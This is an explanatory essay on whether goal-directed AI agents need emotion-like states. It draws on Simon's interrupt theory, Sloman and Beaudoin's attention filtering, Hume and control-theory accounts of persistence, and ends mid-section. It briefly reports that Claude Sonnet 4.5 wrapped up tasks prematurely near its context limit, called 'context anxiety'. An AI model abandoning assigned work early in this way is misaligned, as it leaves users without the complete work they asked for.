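# Whether goal-directed AI needs something that functions like emotion

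## What it means to say that an agent needs emotion

According to some theories in psychology, neuroscience and computer science, emotions interrupt an activity when something more urgent comes up, rank competing goals, and determine when to persist and when to give up. If these theories are right, an artificial system that pursues goals might need something that performs the same functions. This question now has practical importance because developers run language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, as agents that plan, act and correct their own work for hours. The argument does not depend on whether any AI has feelings.

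Suppose a coding agent has to move an online shop to a new payment library. It has rewritten most of the code, and three subgoals remain: the refund module, the instructions for other programmers, and a test that passed yesterday and now fails. The agent has about a tenth of its budget left, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The failing test may point to a bug that charges customers twice, or the test itself may be out of date, and finding out could use up the remaining budget. The agent can investigate the test, leave it and finish the refunds, ask a person, or stop and report. Something in the system determines which of these it does, and the question is whether that mechanism should be called emotion.

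Developers already build agents that face this choice. Anthropic's documentation page *Task budgets* describes a setting that shows a Claude model a running count of the tokens it has left, so that it can prioritise its work and finish cleanly before they run out.

### Agents, harnesses and goals

Capability is what a system can do when it fully uses what it has. Goal-directedness is the degree to which its behaviour works towards an outcome and adjusts when something blocks the route. The coding agent that never finds out why the test fails may lack the skill, or it may have it but stop looking after two attempts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) call capability a confounder in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, because consistent failure alone does not show that a system was not pursuing the goal.

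One way to avoid the problem is to define goal-directedness relative to capability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The paper measures this by dividing the model's improvement over random action by the improvement it would achieve if it fully used its relevant capabilities. For example, a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model is skilled enough at measuring blocks to reach 18 cm, but it reaches only 16.5 cm because it measures each block just once. It scores 0.5. A weaker model that fully uses its capabilities scores 1, even if its tower is shorter.

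A language model agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and continues until it or its software stops. That software, called the harness, supplies the model's task, tools, memory, budgets and triggers. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) treats the loop as necessary because a system without one answers once and stops. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as determining what information the model receives, which tools it may call, how the system recovers from failures and when execution may stop.

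The part of a coding agent that picks its next step can be outside the model. In one coding system Anthropic built, an initial agent broke a specification into a task list and a second agent implemented the features one at a time, so much of the planning was done before the second agent wrote any code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model working together. Anyone who claims that agents need emotion therefore has to say whether the model needs it or the combination does. If the combination does, scheduling code in the harness might already serve the function of emotion.

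A subgoal is an intermediate result that a system pursues because it serves a larger goal, whereas a final goal is an outcome it pursues for its own sake. Arghal and colleagues put a language model agent in a small grid where it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to a goal square. The agent succeeded every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Something that looks like a subgoal can evidently still influence an agent's behaviour when it no longer serves a larger goal.

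The coding agent's final goal is harder to classify because a user assigned it the migration. The cognitive scientist Luc Beaudoin, writing as luccogzest in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, distinguishes top-level goals, which arise from an agent's own motivational architecture, from goals the agent derives to serve other goals. Many AI systems can break a task into subgoals, but producing and revising their own top-level motives is much more difficult. Emotion might matter for that without being necessary to finish a payment migration.

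### Having a goal, choosing between goals, keeping at one

Arguments about emotion and goals tend to conflate three abilities that are separable in practice. Having a goal means organising behaviour around some outcome. Choosing between goals means deciding which one gets attention and effort next. Keeping at a goal means continuing through setbacks, and it includes dropping the goal once further effort is no longer worthwhile.

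A system can have a goal without ever having to choose what to do next, as when an agent works through a fixed list. It can also choose without having any real goal, as a print queue does when it selects the next document. Persistence is a separate ability. The coding agent might be right to pick the failing test but give up on it one attempt too early, which would be a failure of persistence rather than ranking. In one of their tests, Everitt and colleagues isolate persistence by making a half-built tower collapse and recording whether the model starts again.

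The theories concern different abilities. Herbert Simon's 1967 proposal that emotion is an interrupt protecting urgent goals is mostly about choosing between goals. The idea that feeling supplies motivation is about having a goal and persisting with it. Support for one of these claims is not support for the others, since a person or program that cannot rank its goals may still have all of them.

### Emotion without the question of feeling

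A functional definition identifies a state by what causes it and what it then changes. Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, explains the idea with memory. People have an experience when they remember something, but nobody supposes that a laptop has one when it retrieves an image from its memory, because "memory" there means only the capacity to store information for later use. Biologists who study emotion in animals also define it functionally. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, treats emotions as functional states that are conceptually independent of conscious experience, and adds that this does not mean animals have no such experience. The definition separates the tractable question of what an emotional state does from the very hard question of whether it is consciously experienced.

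This use of "emotion" is contested. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* notes that the emotion researchers Lisa Feldman Barrett and Joseph LeDoux would reserve emotional language for consciously experienced states. A reader who agrees with them can replace "emotion" with "emotion-like state" throughout without changing the argument about what an agent needs.

Four neighbouring words need fixing, and Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, supply most of what is needed:

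- An emotion is a transient central state that coordinates changes across cognition, behaviour and physiology, and that starts when the system appraises something as relevant to its goals or needs. (Their full definition includes subjective experience, which they then set aside.)
- A mood lasts longer, is usually weaker, and has no particular trigger.
- Affect is the family to which both belong: states that register things as good or bad for the system.
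- Valence is the positive or negative side of such a state.

If the failing test set off a brief state that turned the coding agent's whole effort towards the payment code, that would resemble an emotion. If a day of failed tests left it cautious about every file it touched, that would resemble a mood. Both would be forms of affect with negative valence.

### Three readings of "requires"

"Goal-directed AI requires emotion" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it are often defending different ones.

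- (a) The conceptual reading: nothing could count as pursuing goals without emotion.
- (b) The practical reading: any agent with limited time in an unpredictable world will in practice need it.
- (c) The inheritance reading: systems that learn from human text happen to acquire it.

The conceptual reading makes the strongest claim, and one clear case of goal pursuit without emotion would refute it. It also has the awkward implication that today's coding agents either have emotions in the functional sense or only appear to pursue goals. Its appeal comes from the idea that a motive is a kind of emotion. A reader commenting on *Getting Emotional*, a sceptical post on the blog Conscious Entities, asked what a "drive" could be if it is not an emotion.

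On the practical reading, the claim that an agent needs emotion is about design, so it has to be judged against alternative designs. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) describes the kind of role that defenders of this reading have in mind: emotions as control processes that bias retrieval, evaluation and action selection under uncertainty and limited resources. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, whom *Getting Emotional* criticizes, gives the example of a car that breaks down in the desert. A sense of urgency pushes the driver towards a quick fix, where a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. The blog replies that one can recognize urgency calmly, and that panic may well block the search for a solution. The example can't settle much until someone specifies how the calm AI plans. It will also choose the quick fix if it takes time into account, and it is a bad planner if it doesn't.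 Defenders of the practical reading would still have to show that emotion is the only feasible remedy for bad planning.

The inheritance reading concerns where a particular kind of system got its parts. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe a plausible route in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. A model learning to predict human writing does better if it represents the emotional states of the people in that writing, since frustrated and satisfied customers write different messages. Developers then train the same model to play an assistant, and it can draw on what it learned about people to play that role. The researchers found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence the model's behavior.

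One moment they recorded resembles the opening case. As Rust retells it, a pattern that stands for "desperate" became active when Claude recognised that it had used a considerable part of its budget, and the model then reasoned that it should be efficient and get on with the remaining tasks. If the coding agent has the same pattern, and that pattern causes it to switch from the failing test to the refunds, that would be good evidence for the inheritance reading.

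It would have no bearing on the other two readings. Suppose the developers had a short program in the harness choose subgoals instead of the model. For each subgoal, the program multiplies the value of finishing by the chance of success and divides by the number of tokens it expects to use. If the test is worth 10 points, has a 30% chance of success and would take 40,000 tokens, it scores 0.75 per 10,000 tokens. If the refund module is worth 6 points, has a 90% chance and would take 20,000 tokens, it scores 2.7, so the agent turns to the refunds, as it did before. The agent still seems to be pursuing the migration, which is evidence against the conceptual reading unless the calculation itself can be counted as an emotion. The practical reading depends on whether the program continues to do as well when its estimates are poor and the situation changes while it runs. The existence of a "desperate"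 pattern in Claude is not evidence either way.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that models trained on human text presumably also learn representations of hunger and fatigue, but nobody concludes from this that a coding agent needs hunger. They add that emotion concepts shape the assistant's behaviour far more often than hunger or fatigue. That is a reason to study emotion concepts, but a part can have a lot of influence in one design and be absent from a better one. Conversely, if a future system learned without any human text and showed no trace of emotion concepts, it might still need some equivalent that it had to get another way.

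### The trivial version

The claim that an agent needs emotion is trivially true if every mechanism that sets priorities counts as an emotion. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman complained that people who argue that intelligence needs emotion are sometimes only defending the truism that action needs motivation and selecting between options needs preferences. "Emotion" can also have the narrower meaning people have in mind when they call someone emotional, where one subsystem disrupts the normal working of another. Sloman thinks the claim is false in that sense, because such states can get in the way of sensible decisions. A general preference for saving effort and the fear of a stampeding herd differ too much to share the label "emotion", though both can be called "affect".

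In engineering, it is easy to slip into the broad sense. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of attempts to build emotion into AI, describes a planning system in which an "emotion selector" reorders subtasks according to the agent's emotional state. Renaming the selector and its input variables would not change how the program runs. In a looser example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, the most text it can take in at once, and that this behaviour is sometimes called "context anxiety". The company addressed it by adding context resets to the harness. The name describes the behaviour vividly but is not evidence about the mechanism behind it.

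By the same broad usage, the program that divides value by cost and the print queue would both count as emotions. To be worth arguing over, the claim that an agent needs emotion must name features that a priority mechanism could lack. Adolphs places emotions between reflexes, which are too narrow and rigid, and deliberate goal-directed behaviour, which is too slow. Emotions combine many signals into one central state, such as a representation of threat, which then coordinates many effects at once. Adolphs excludes hunger and moods, and doubts that the brain's general reward system should count. Baciadonna and colleagues list seven building blocks of emotion: persistence after the trigger has gone, intensity that scales with the trigger, valence, generalisation to similar situations, coordination of the whole organism, automaticity, and social communication.

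The dividing program fails most of that list because it recalculates its numbers at each step and changes only the order of work. A substantive candidate would be a state that rises when the payment test fails, in proportion to how bad the failure looks, and outlasts the failure. While the state lasts, the agent rereads unrelated code for similar faults, tries fewer risky edits, recalls earlier payment bugs and puts the documentation last. Some items on the biologists' list matter less here (a coding agent working alone has no one to signal to). Persistence and system-wide coordination probably matter most, because an ordinary scheduler lacks them.

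A system could have a state that functions like emotion without needing it. Sloman and Croucher argued in 1981 that the mechanisms a robot needs to act intelligently with limited resources in fast-changing surroundings would inevitably make emotional states possible, because a fast, crude process must be able to interrupt a slower one. Many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotions, but Sloman later clarified that intelligence can require a mechanism without requiring the states that arise as its side effects. The coding agent may need the ability to set aside the documentation when a payment test fails, but the lasting, system-wide disturbance that sometimes follows is only a side effect of that ability.

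## Emotion as an interrupt that protects urgent goals

In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote that human thinking starts out bound up with feelings and nearly always serves several motives at once, whereas computer models of thinking had one goal and no emotions. Herbert Simon developed his interrupt theory in response. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he accepted Neisser's description and tried to show that a program could have both multiple motives and emotions, using parts that programmers already knew how to build. Simon was writing about people, but his theory is also a design for a machine because it relies on those parts.

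### One thing at a time

Simon assumed that the brain is, for practical purposes, a serial processor, in which only a few things happen at a time. Its basic operations handle about seven familiar items in a tenth of a second. Memorising one pair of nonsense syllables takes around 30 seconds, during which not much else can go on. He also argued more generally that parts working in parallel must be coordinated if they depend on one another, and that whatever coordinates them ends up working serially.

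A serial processor has to do its work in some order, and Simon used a hierarchy of goals to set that order. His example is a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. It alternates two smaller programs, one for walking a block and one for crossing an intersection, until the walker arrives. The program for walking a block alternates left and right steps, so every step serves the top-level goal. A language model agent that works down a task list has roughly the same structure.

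Each smaller program must end at some point and hand control back to the one above it. Simon listed four conditions that can end it, which the coding agent's failing payment test can illustrate:

- Achievement: the processor has reached the subgoal. The agent finds the bug that charges customers twice.
- Satisficing: the result is good enough. The agent blocks duplicate charges without finding out why they occur.
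- Impatience: the time is up, and the processor may take the best option so far. The agent stops after 20,000 tokens.
- Discouragement: the processor has tried a certain set of methods and they have failed. The agent has checked three explanations and none of them fits.

A programmer can write impatience or discouragement as a simple test on a counter, and Simon pointed out that chess programs already contained rules of this kind. These rules control persistence and belong to the half of the theory that doesn't involve emotion. Simon didn't say how to set the limits, though. Whether 20,000 tokens is too few depends on how likely the next attempt is to succeed, which a counter alone doesn't measure.

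### Several goals without emotion

A serial processor can serve several goals by putting them in a queue. If a person gets hungry while busy, eating is put off until the current program ends. According to Simon, this works only if the goals together need a small fraction of the available time and each arises well before it has to be met. A fixed cycle with a slot for each goal can replace the queue for needs that return on a regular schedule, such as sleep.

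The other method is to put several criteria into one goal. Simon's gentleman satisfies his hunger by eating cooked, legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork while wearing a dinner jacket. Simon saw no need to single out one of these criteria as the real goal, since the man's goal could equally be described as dining in his jacket. Chess programs of the time similarly weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre.

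Simon concluded that a serial processor can respond to many needs and goals "without requiring any special mechanisms to represent affect or emotion". People who cite him for the claim that goals need emotion tend to leave this out. On Simon's theory, pursuing goals does not by definition require emotion. He thought the programs of his day looked single-minded mostly because programmers had given them oversimplified criteria.

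### When a queue is too slow

The queue fails when a goal's deadline falls before its turn. This seldom matters in a mild environment, but Simon thought that real environments are often not mild. He therefore added an interrupt system with two requirements. First, some processing must run almost continuously to notice urgent conditions, either in parallel with the main work or in frequent short turns on the same processor. Second, the noticing program must be able to set aside the current work, which the processor may then resume or abandon.

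He named three sources of interruption: events in the environment, such as a loud noise; bodily needs; and associations in memory, as when a thought makes someone anxious. A bodily need interrupts when the drive it produces rises past a threshold. The longer an animal goes without water, the stronger its drive to drink, until the drive interrupts whatever the animal is doing.

A disk monitor works the same way. Take a program that processes data for six hours and writes its results to a disk that is 80% full when it starts. The results fill the disk at 5 percentage points an hour, and a full disk destroys the job. At 90%, which the disk reaches at hour 2, a monitor requests a clean-up. If that request joins a queue, it waits for the job to finish at hour 6, but the disk is full at hour 4 and the job dies with two hours of work left. If the request can interrupt, the job pauses at hour 2,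 cleaning takes half an hour, and the remaining four hours of work end at hour 6.5. (The clean-up has to bring the disk below 80%, because those four hours will add another 20 points.)

The threshold has to leave enough time for the clean-up. At 90% the disk has 10 points left, which gives two hours' warning at the present rate, four times what the clean-up needs. Suppose another program starts writing to the disk, raising the total rate to 20 points an hour, and continues during the clean-up. The warning then shrinks to half an hour. Because the clean-up frees no space until it ends, at any faster rate the alarm comes too late. Simon made the same point about hunger, which has to start early enough to allow for the expected search for food.

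A fixed cycle with a clean-up every three hours would also have saved this job, as would a scheduler that forecast the disk's level at the start. But both depend on knowing the rate in advance, and the case for interrupts is that an agent often can't know it. So Simon's argument supports the practical reading only when the agent can do few things at once, some of its goals have deadlines, and it can't predict when they will become urgent.

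### Is an interrupt an emotion?

Simon's case for calling an interrupt like the disk monitor an emotion rests on what a sudden, intense stimulus does to people. It disrupts the brain's electrical activity and arouses the autonomic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, and people usually report feelings as well. He took the disruption to be the interruption itself, and the arousal and feelings to be its results. He cited evidence that animals still show normal emotional behaviour after losing much of the connection between the brain and the autonomic system. In his conclusion he equated the interruption mechanism with emotion.

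Equating interruption with emotion is the weakest step in the paper. Simon's examples of existing interrupts included EPAM, a program that simulated people learning lists of nonsense syllables. When EPAM detected that the apparatus had turned to a new syllable, it interrupted its learning to attend to it. If interruption is emotion, EPAM had emotions in 1963, which hardly anyone would accept. EPAM and the disk monitor both lack a state that outlasts its trigger and coordinates the whole system, and those features made the claim about emotion worth arguing over. Simon himself called emotion a "mixed bag" of phenomena and doubted that his theory covered being moved by music. His argument gives good reason to think an agent in an unpredictable world needs interrupts, but much less reason to think it needs emotions.

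### Why skill should reduce interruption

Simon also predicted that interruptions and signs of emotion become rarer with practice, which bears on very capable systems. An unskilled cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road, while a practiced one does so less often. Simon explains that the cyclist's program has changed from conversing, with frequent interruptions, to conversing while keeping balance. Balance is now one of the goal's criteria instead of a reason to interrupt it. Practice also improves the response to a wobble, so the cyclist is less likely to overcorrect and cause another.

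The disk job can change in the same way. If a programmer rewrites it to delete its temporary files as it goes, the disk never reaches 90% and the alarm never fires. The job still needs disk space, but it meets that need without an interrupt. On this theory, a highly skilled agent would show very little that resembles emotion during familiar work, and more when it had to handle something unexpected before a deadline.

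Simon supported the prediction with everyday observation rather than an experiment, and his own account of social life weakens it. People learn to predict one another, which reduces interruption, so an experienced salesman finds customers less stressful. But people also learn more cues that call for interruption, such as a slight change in someone's expression. Simon admitted that these two kinds of learning have opposite effects and that his theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. The same problem presumably arises outside social life. For example, an expert programmer may stop work over a log message that a beginner would scroll past. Learning can also make responses worse. If a person is interrupted and still fails to meet the need, the painful result may make the next response hastier and less useful.

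Simon's theory also allows emotion to fade without weakening the motivation to pursue a goal. The skilled cyclist is alarmed less often but wants to reach the destination as much as before. If emotion supplied that motivation, one might expect the two to fade together.

### The nursemaid and the attention filter

An agent that responds to every alarm gets nothing done. Simon only hints at a remedy, predicting that a rat with a stronger original drive would be less sensitive to interruption. Aaron Sloman and colleagues in Britain spent much of the following decades on the problem. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) shifted the discussion from alarms to motives. They argued that fulfilling or violating one motive, even in imagination, can disturb the processes that other motives have started, as can triggering what they called a "motive-generator". They concluded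 that understanding emotions requires a theory of motives and of the overall architecture of a mind.

Luc Beaudoin worked out such an architecture with Sloman and developed it in a 1994 doctoral thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991), Beaudoin and Sloman give each new goal a level of "insistence", a quick, rough measure of its importance and urgency. A filter keeps goals from getting any attention if their insistence is below a threshold, which rises when the agent is busy with something urgent and important. In the disk example, such a filter could hold back the 90% alarm during a ten-minute database write that must not stop halfway. The disk would fill by less than one percentage point in that time.

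Working out how much a goal matters is a separate, slower process. Beaudoin and Sloman assess goals by importance, urgency, cost and opportunity, and they distinguish two kinds of urgency. One is the time left before a goal becomes impossible, such as the fifteen minutes left at a quarter to five to catch a five o'clock train. The other is the gradual loss of a goal's value with delay, as when a student loses five points for each day a paper is late. Beaudoin and Sloman also doubt that an agent can combine these assessments into one number, because a goal that serves a person's health and one that serves their friendships may have no common scale. If they are right, a program that ranks subgoals by dividing value by cost, like the one imagined for the coding agent, works only where someone has already decided how to compare the values.

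The test case is a simulated nursery. Robot babies wander around, run down their batteries, hit one another when crowded and fall into ditches. Simple robot nannies watch them and send signals to a nursemaid, a more intelligent but immobile machine that plans and sends back orders. The nursemaid can't deal with every signal, so it has to choose which ones to handle.

In one scenario, the nursemaid first notices that an area holds four babies, one more than is safe, which produces a signal of intensity 3. Two time steps later, a nanny reports a baby with a low battery, which produces a signal of intensity 4. The nursemaid orders a nanny to move a baby out of the crowded area and starts to work on the battery problem. Then it infers that an older baby is missing, which produces a signal of intensity 5 and interrupts its planning. It asks every nanny what it can see, sets a reminder to send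 out a search if the baby is still missing, and returns to the battery problem. While doing this, it overlooks another baby with a low battery.

The design allows for this oversight because a filter that evaluated every signal properly would use up the thinking time it exists to protect. The filter has to be quick, so it makes mistakes. Beaudoin and Sloman were specifying a program that Beaudoin was then building, so the scenario shows what they required of the nursemaid. It doesn't compare the filter's performance with that of any alternative.

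### Emotions as signals that redirect the whole system

The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird proposed in 1987 that emotions do more than interrupt. As Beaudoin and Sloman summarise the theory, the mind consists of modules that communicate partly through signals with no sentence-like content. When the mind's estimate of how a plan will turn out changes a great deal, an emotion signal locks the modules into a "mode" in which they focus on a limited set of goals and events. The five or so modes correspond to happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger and disgust. Each tends to inhibit the others and to favour certain courses of action.

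This theory comes closer than Simon's interrupt to what people usually mean by emotion. If the coding agent had such modes and its payment test failed, the interrupt would make it open the test. An anxiety mode would also change the rest of its behavior, making it look for other threats to the payment system and postpone unrelated work. The theory also covers good news, which a system of alarms leaves out.

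Beaudoin and Sloman object that people go through changes of this kind all day without becoming emotional. For example, when a plan looks less promising, they revise it and concentrate on a few options. Beaudoin and Sloman think that making emotion depend on the goal's importance doesn't help, because people can also replan "coldly" for goals that matter a great deal to them. Oatley and Johnson-Laird could answer that an emotion also needs bodily changes and a distinctive feel, but they would then need to explain why only some transitions have those features.

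Beaudoin and Sloman's objection was about what emotions are, but it also weakens the case that an agent needs them. If a person can replan just as well without emotion, the emotional mode isn't necessary for replanning. Oatley and Johnson-Laird would need evidence that replanning without emotion is slower or worse when many modules have to change course together. That seems plausible for a brain, but a program may have quicker ways to update all its parts when the plan changes.

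### Perturbance

Simon, following the psychologist Donald Hebb, held that emotional stimuli interrupt behaviour more often than they disrupt it. For example, a trained soldier who hears an approaching aircraft stops what they are doing and carries out a long, organised sequence of actions. An intense stimulus disrupts behaviour when it persists and keeps interrupting the response to it, so that no organised response can develop.

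Sloman's group built a theory of emotion around a related failure. The attention filter relies on insistence, which is only a rough guess, so a thought can get through even after the agent has properly considered and rejected it. Someone in love may decide to think about work and find that thoughts of the other person keep coming back. The group called this partial loss of control over attention a perturbance. *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (Sloman, 2001) gives grief, infatuation, humiliation and excited anticipation as examples. A perturbance is a tendency, so it can exist even when no thoughts are intruding. For example, a very demanding task may keep thoughts of the other person out for an hour without ending the infatuation.

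Sloman divides the mind into three layers that run at the same time, and assigns a class of emotions to each. The reactive layer responds directly to what it detects and produces primary emotions, such as being startled. The deliberative layer can consider what would happen if the agent did something, which makes apprehension and relief possible. The third layer, which Beaudoin named "meta-management", monitors and redirects the agent's own thinking. Perturbances, which Sloman later called tertiary emotions, depend on this layer because an agent can lose control of its attention only if it already had some. Sloman suggests that newborn babies may lack this layer and so be incapable of humiliation.

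The disk monitor can't have a perturbance because nothing in it decides what to attend to, but a more elaborate agent could. Suppose an engineer attaches a second disk and the agent concludes that space is no longer a problem. If the old disk's alarm still gets past the filter every few minutes and makes the agent stop to look at a problem it has already dismissed, the agent has lost some control over its attention. This fault is an unintended side effect of a filter the agent needs.

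### By-product or component?

Sloman therefore argues that intelligence doesn't need emotions, only mechanisms that produce them as a side effect. An agent with faster processing and more complete information would have less need for fast mechanisms to override its slow ones.

Sloman illustrates the point with operating systems. A computer that runs several programs at once can start "thrashing", spending more time moving them in and out of memory than doing useful work. A fault that limited the machine to one program would end both the thrashing and the benefits of running several programs, but it would not follow that a good operating system needs thrashing. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued that intelligence requires emotion, citing patients whose brain damage had impaired both their emotions and their ability to manage their own lives. Sloman thinks this argument makes the same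 mistake. The damage could have destroyed a mechanism that both abilities depend on.

The comparison with thrashing fits grief and infatuation better than being startled, because thrashing does no useful work, whereas a startled animal's state seems to be the alarm working as it should. Sloman accepts that many emotions have important biological functions, including aggression in defence of a nest. If primary emotions are simply alarms operating, and agents in fast-changing surroundings need alarms, then those agents need something that functions like a primary emotion. Sloman could reply that an alarm can also work without producing anything worth calling an emotion, as the disk monitor does, but the remaining disagreement would then be mostly about the word "emotion".

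In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) of IBM replied to Sloman that designers should deliberately include emotion as a component. They argue that it coordinates the layers of a mind and lets an agent respond to situations its designers never foresaw. Without it, the designers would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each. They also think emotion gives experiences their significance and helps an agent acquire new goals.

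Their own design, called Joshua Blue, stores concepts as nodes in a network. Activation, which they call "interest", spreads from node to node, and a node that receives enough of it enters the system's equivalent of consciousness. Two mechanisms do the work of emotion:

- Valence: every node carries a positive or negative value, and the whole system has a current value that works like a mood. Nodes that match the mood receive more interest, so a system in a negative state tends to recall negative experiences.
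- Arousal: a single level for the whole system makes some nodes more likely to enter consciousness and changes how widely attention spreads. The builders say that this provides urgency and makes it unnecessary to program urgency into decisions separately.

Joshua Blue has the system-wide coordination that Simon's interrupt lacked, but the paper doesn't show that it works better. Alvarado and colleagues describe the design and the abilities they expected to emerge from it, such as language understanding and common sense, but they don't compare it with a version that lacked valence and arousal. They also misread Sloman as saying that emotion, as a by-product, has no causal role in thought or behaviour. A by-product can have large effects. For example, thrashing drastically slows a computer, and a perturbance changes what a person thinks about.

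Alvarado and colleagues are closer to Sloman than they seem. They agree that he is right to ask why a system would need emotion once its designers have specified how it should respond to each situation. They claim that a system needs emotion to learn those responses as humans do. This is much narrower than the claim that any agent with goals needs emotion, and whether another way of learning would work as well is an empirical question.

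### Where the goals come from

All these theories explain how an agent decides between goals, and most of them take the goals as given. In Simon's theory, drives such as hunger evoke goals, and evolution supplied the drives. An interrupt can install new goals, but it does so by calling up an innate or learned response. An animal can learn that a certain sound means danger without having to learn to avoid danger. The disk monitor is even simpler, since a person decided that a full disk was bad and chose the 90% threshold.

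Oatley and Johnson-Laird's emotion signals depend on how well a plan is going, so the agent must already have a plan. The psychologist Nico Frijda, whose theory Beaudoin and Sloman also discuss, holds that emotions arise when the mind detects that something has satisfied or violated a "concern", a state that the system wants to reach, keep or avoid. Beaudoin and Sloman complain that this is really a theory of motivation, but even as a theory of motivation, it also assumes that the agent already has concerns.

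Beaudoin and Sloman also propose motive generators. Their nursemaid has a standing disposition to look after each baby, rather than a single top-level goal from which its other goals follow. When a baby's battery runs low, that disposition generates the goal of recharging it. This explains how a specific goal can appear that nobody assigned and that isn't a step towards a larger goal, but it doesn't explain the disposition itself, which the designers put there. The generators operate before the filter, and an agent with generators but no filter would have plenty of goals and be constantly interrupted.

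Joshua Blue is the best candidate for a theory that covers both. Alvarado and colleagues gave it only two motives, to eliminate pain and to seek pleasure. When an event makes the system feel better or worse in this functional sense, it stores that effect together with the actions that led to it, and the stored states become goals. It could therefore come to pursue things its designers never listed, although they supplied the two original motives. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, Sloman (2009) contrasts reward-based motives like these with motives an agent has because of its architecture. The nursemaid's dispositions look like an example of the second kind. If agents can have architecture-based motives, even pleasure and pain aren't necessary for having goals.

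Joshua Blue gives emotion the largest role of these designs, but even there the goals don't come from the interrupt. Valence supplies the new goals, and arousal supplies the urgency. Without arousal, the system would be worse at dropping one task for another, but it could still learn what to seek.

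## Feeling as the source of motivation and persistence

Simon's interrupt works on goals that something else has supplied. A stronger theory holds that affect supplies those goals by making an agent want an outcome, and that it also keeps the agent working when progress stalls. If so, an agent without affect would have no goals to interrupt.

### Hume on reason and wanting

The classic argument that reason alone can never move anyone to act comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739). Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought we use reason to compare ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what will settle the debt, but the sum doesn't make him want to settle it. Knowing that one thing causes another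 doesn't motivate people either if they are indifferent to both. The coding agent might know that a loop in the payment code charges customers twice and that a fix would take 20,000 tokens. Those facts don't determine what it should do unless double charges are bad for some purpose it has.

How far Hume's view of motivation applies to emotion depends on what he meant by "passion," a word he used very broadly. He included calm desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, which "produce little emotion in the mind" and are known mostly by their effects. He thought people mistake these desires for reason because the two feel so similar. In a later restatement, he wrote that what people commonly call reason is itself "a general and a calm passion" that takes a distant view of things.

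A calm passion in this sense is roughly whatever makes an outcome count for or against an action. The coding agent's aim of finishing the migration would qualify if it steers what the agent does. So Hume's argument, if it works, shows that an agent needs ends as well as beliefs, but not that it needs a state that outlasts its trigger and reorganises the whole system. Philosophers who follow Kant deny even the first claim, and hold that recognising a reason can be enough to move someone.

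Hume also thought that people stop wanting a means as soon as they learn it won't work. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, their agent kept fetching the key, which doesn't fit Hume's account. The agent may have been following a habit from training, which Hume's division into beliefs and passions leaves out.

### Affect as a measure of progress

Hume's argument does little to settle how hard to try or when to stop. In *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect*, the psychologists Carver and Scheier (1990) addressed that question with control theory, the engineering of systems that correct their own errors. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a setting and runs the heating until the two match. Carver and Scheier think people pursue goals through a similar feedback loop, with a second loop that measures how fast the gap is closing and compares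 that speed with an expected rate. In their theory, this second comparison produces affect, which is positive when progress is faster than expected, negative when it is slower, and neutral when it matches the expected rate.

Suppose the coding agent has ten hours to repair 20 failing tests, which sets an expected rate of 2 an hour.

- At 3 an hour, the signal is +1. After four hours the agent has repaired 12 tests, and the other 8 need only 1.3 an hour. It can ease off and give some attention to the documentation.
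- At 1 an hour, the signal is −1. After four hours 16 tests remain, and they need 2.7 an hour. The agent tries harder, perhaps by dropping the documentation and reading the code more closely.
- If it then judges success unlikely, it withdraws. Say that its best effort brings the rate up to 1.5 an hour. Six more hours would add 9 tests and leave it with 13 out of 20. It can give up, or switch to a smaller goal such as repairing the tests that involve payments.

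An agent's success has to be judged separately from its affective signal. Suppose two agents each have to repair 20 tests and have two hours left. The first has repaired 18 but none in the last hour, so its signal is −2. The second has repaired only 10, but 4 of them in the last hour, so its signal is +2. The second agent has the higher signal, but at its current rate it will have repaired only 18 tests by the deadline, while the first needs just two more repairs.

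Simon's theory didn't explain how to choose the limits at which a program gives up. A progress signal gives the agent a basis for choosing them. In the progress-signal theory, a positive signal is a reason to do less rather than more, because the loop tries to bring the error back to zero from either side. An agent built this way therefore wouldn't try to feel as good as possible.

The signal can mislead. If one faulty line breaks 15 of the 20 tests, an agent that fixes it in the first hour gets a signal of +13 and eases off just as it reaches the five hard ones. The theory also explains only persistence, because it assumes the agent already has a goal from which to measure the gap. And a subtraction in the harness could compute the same number, so an agent could have the signal without having anything closer to an emotion than the disk monitor has. Experimenters can directly test whether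 language model agents respond to repeated failure in this way.

### Machines with needs of their own

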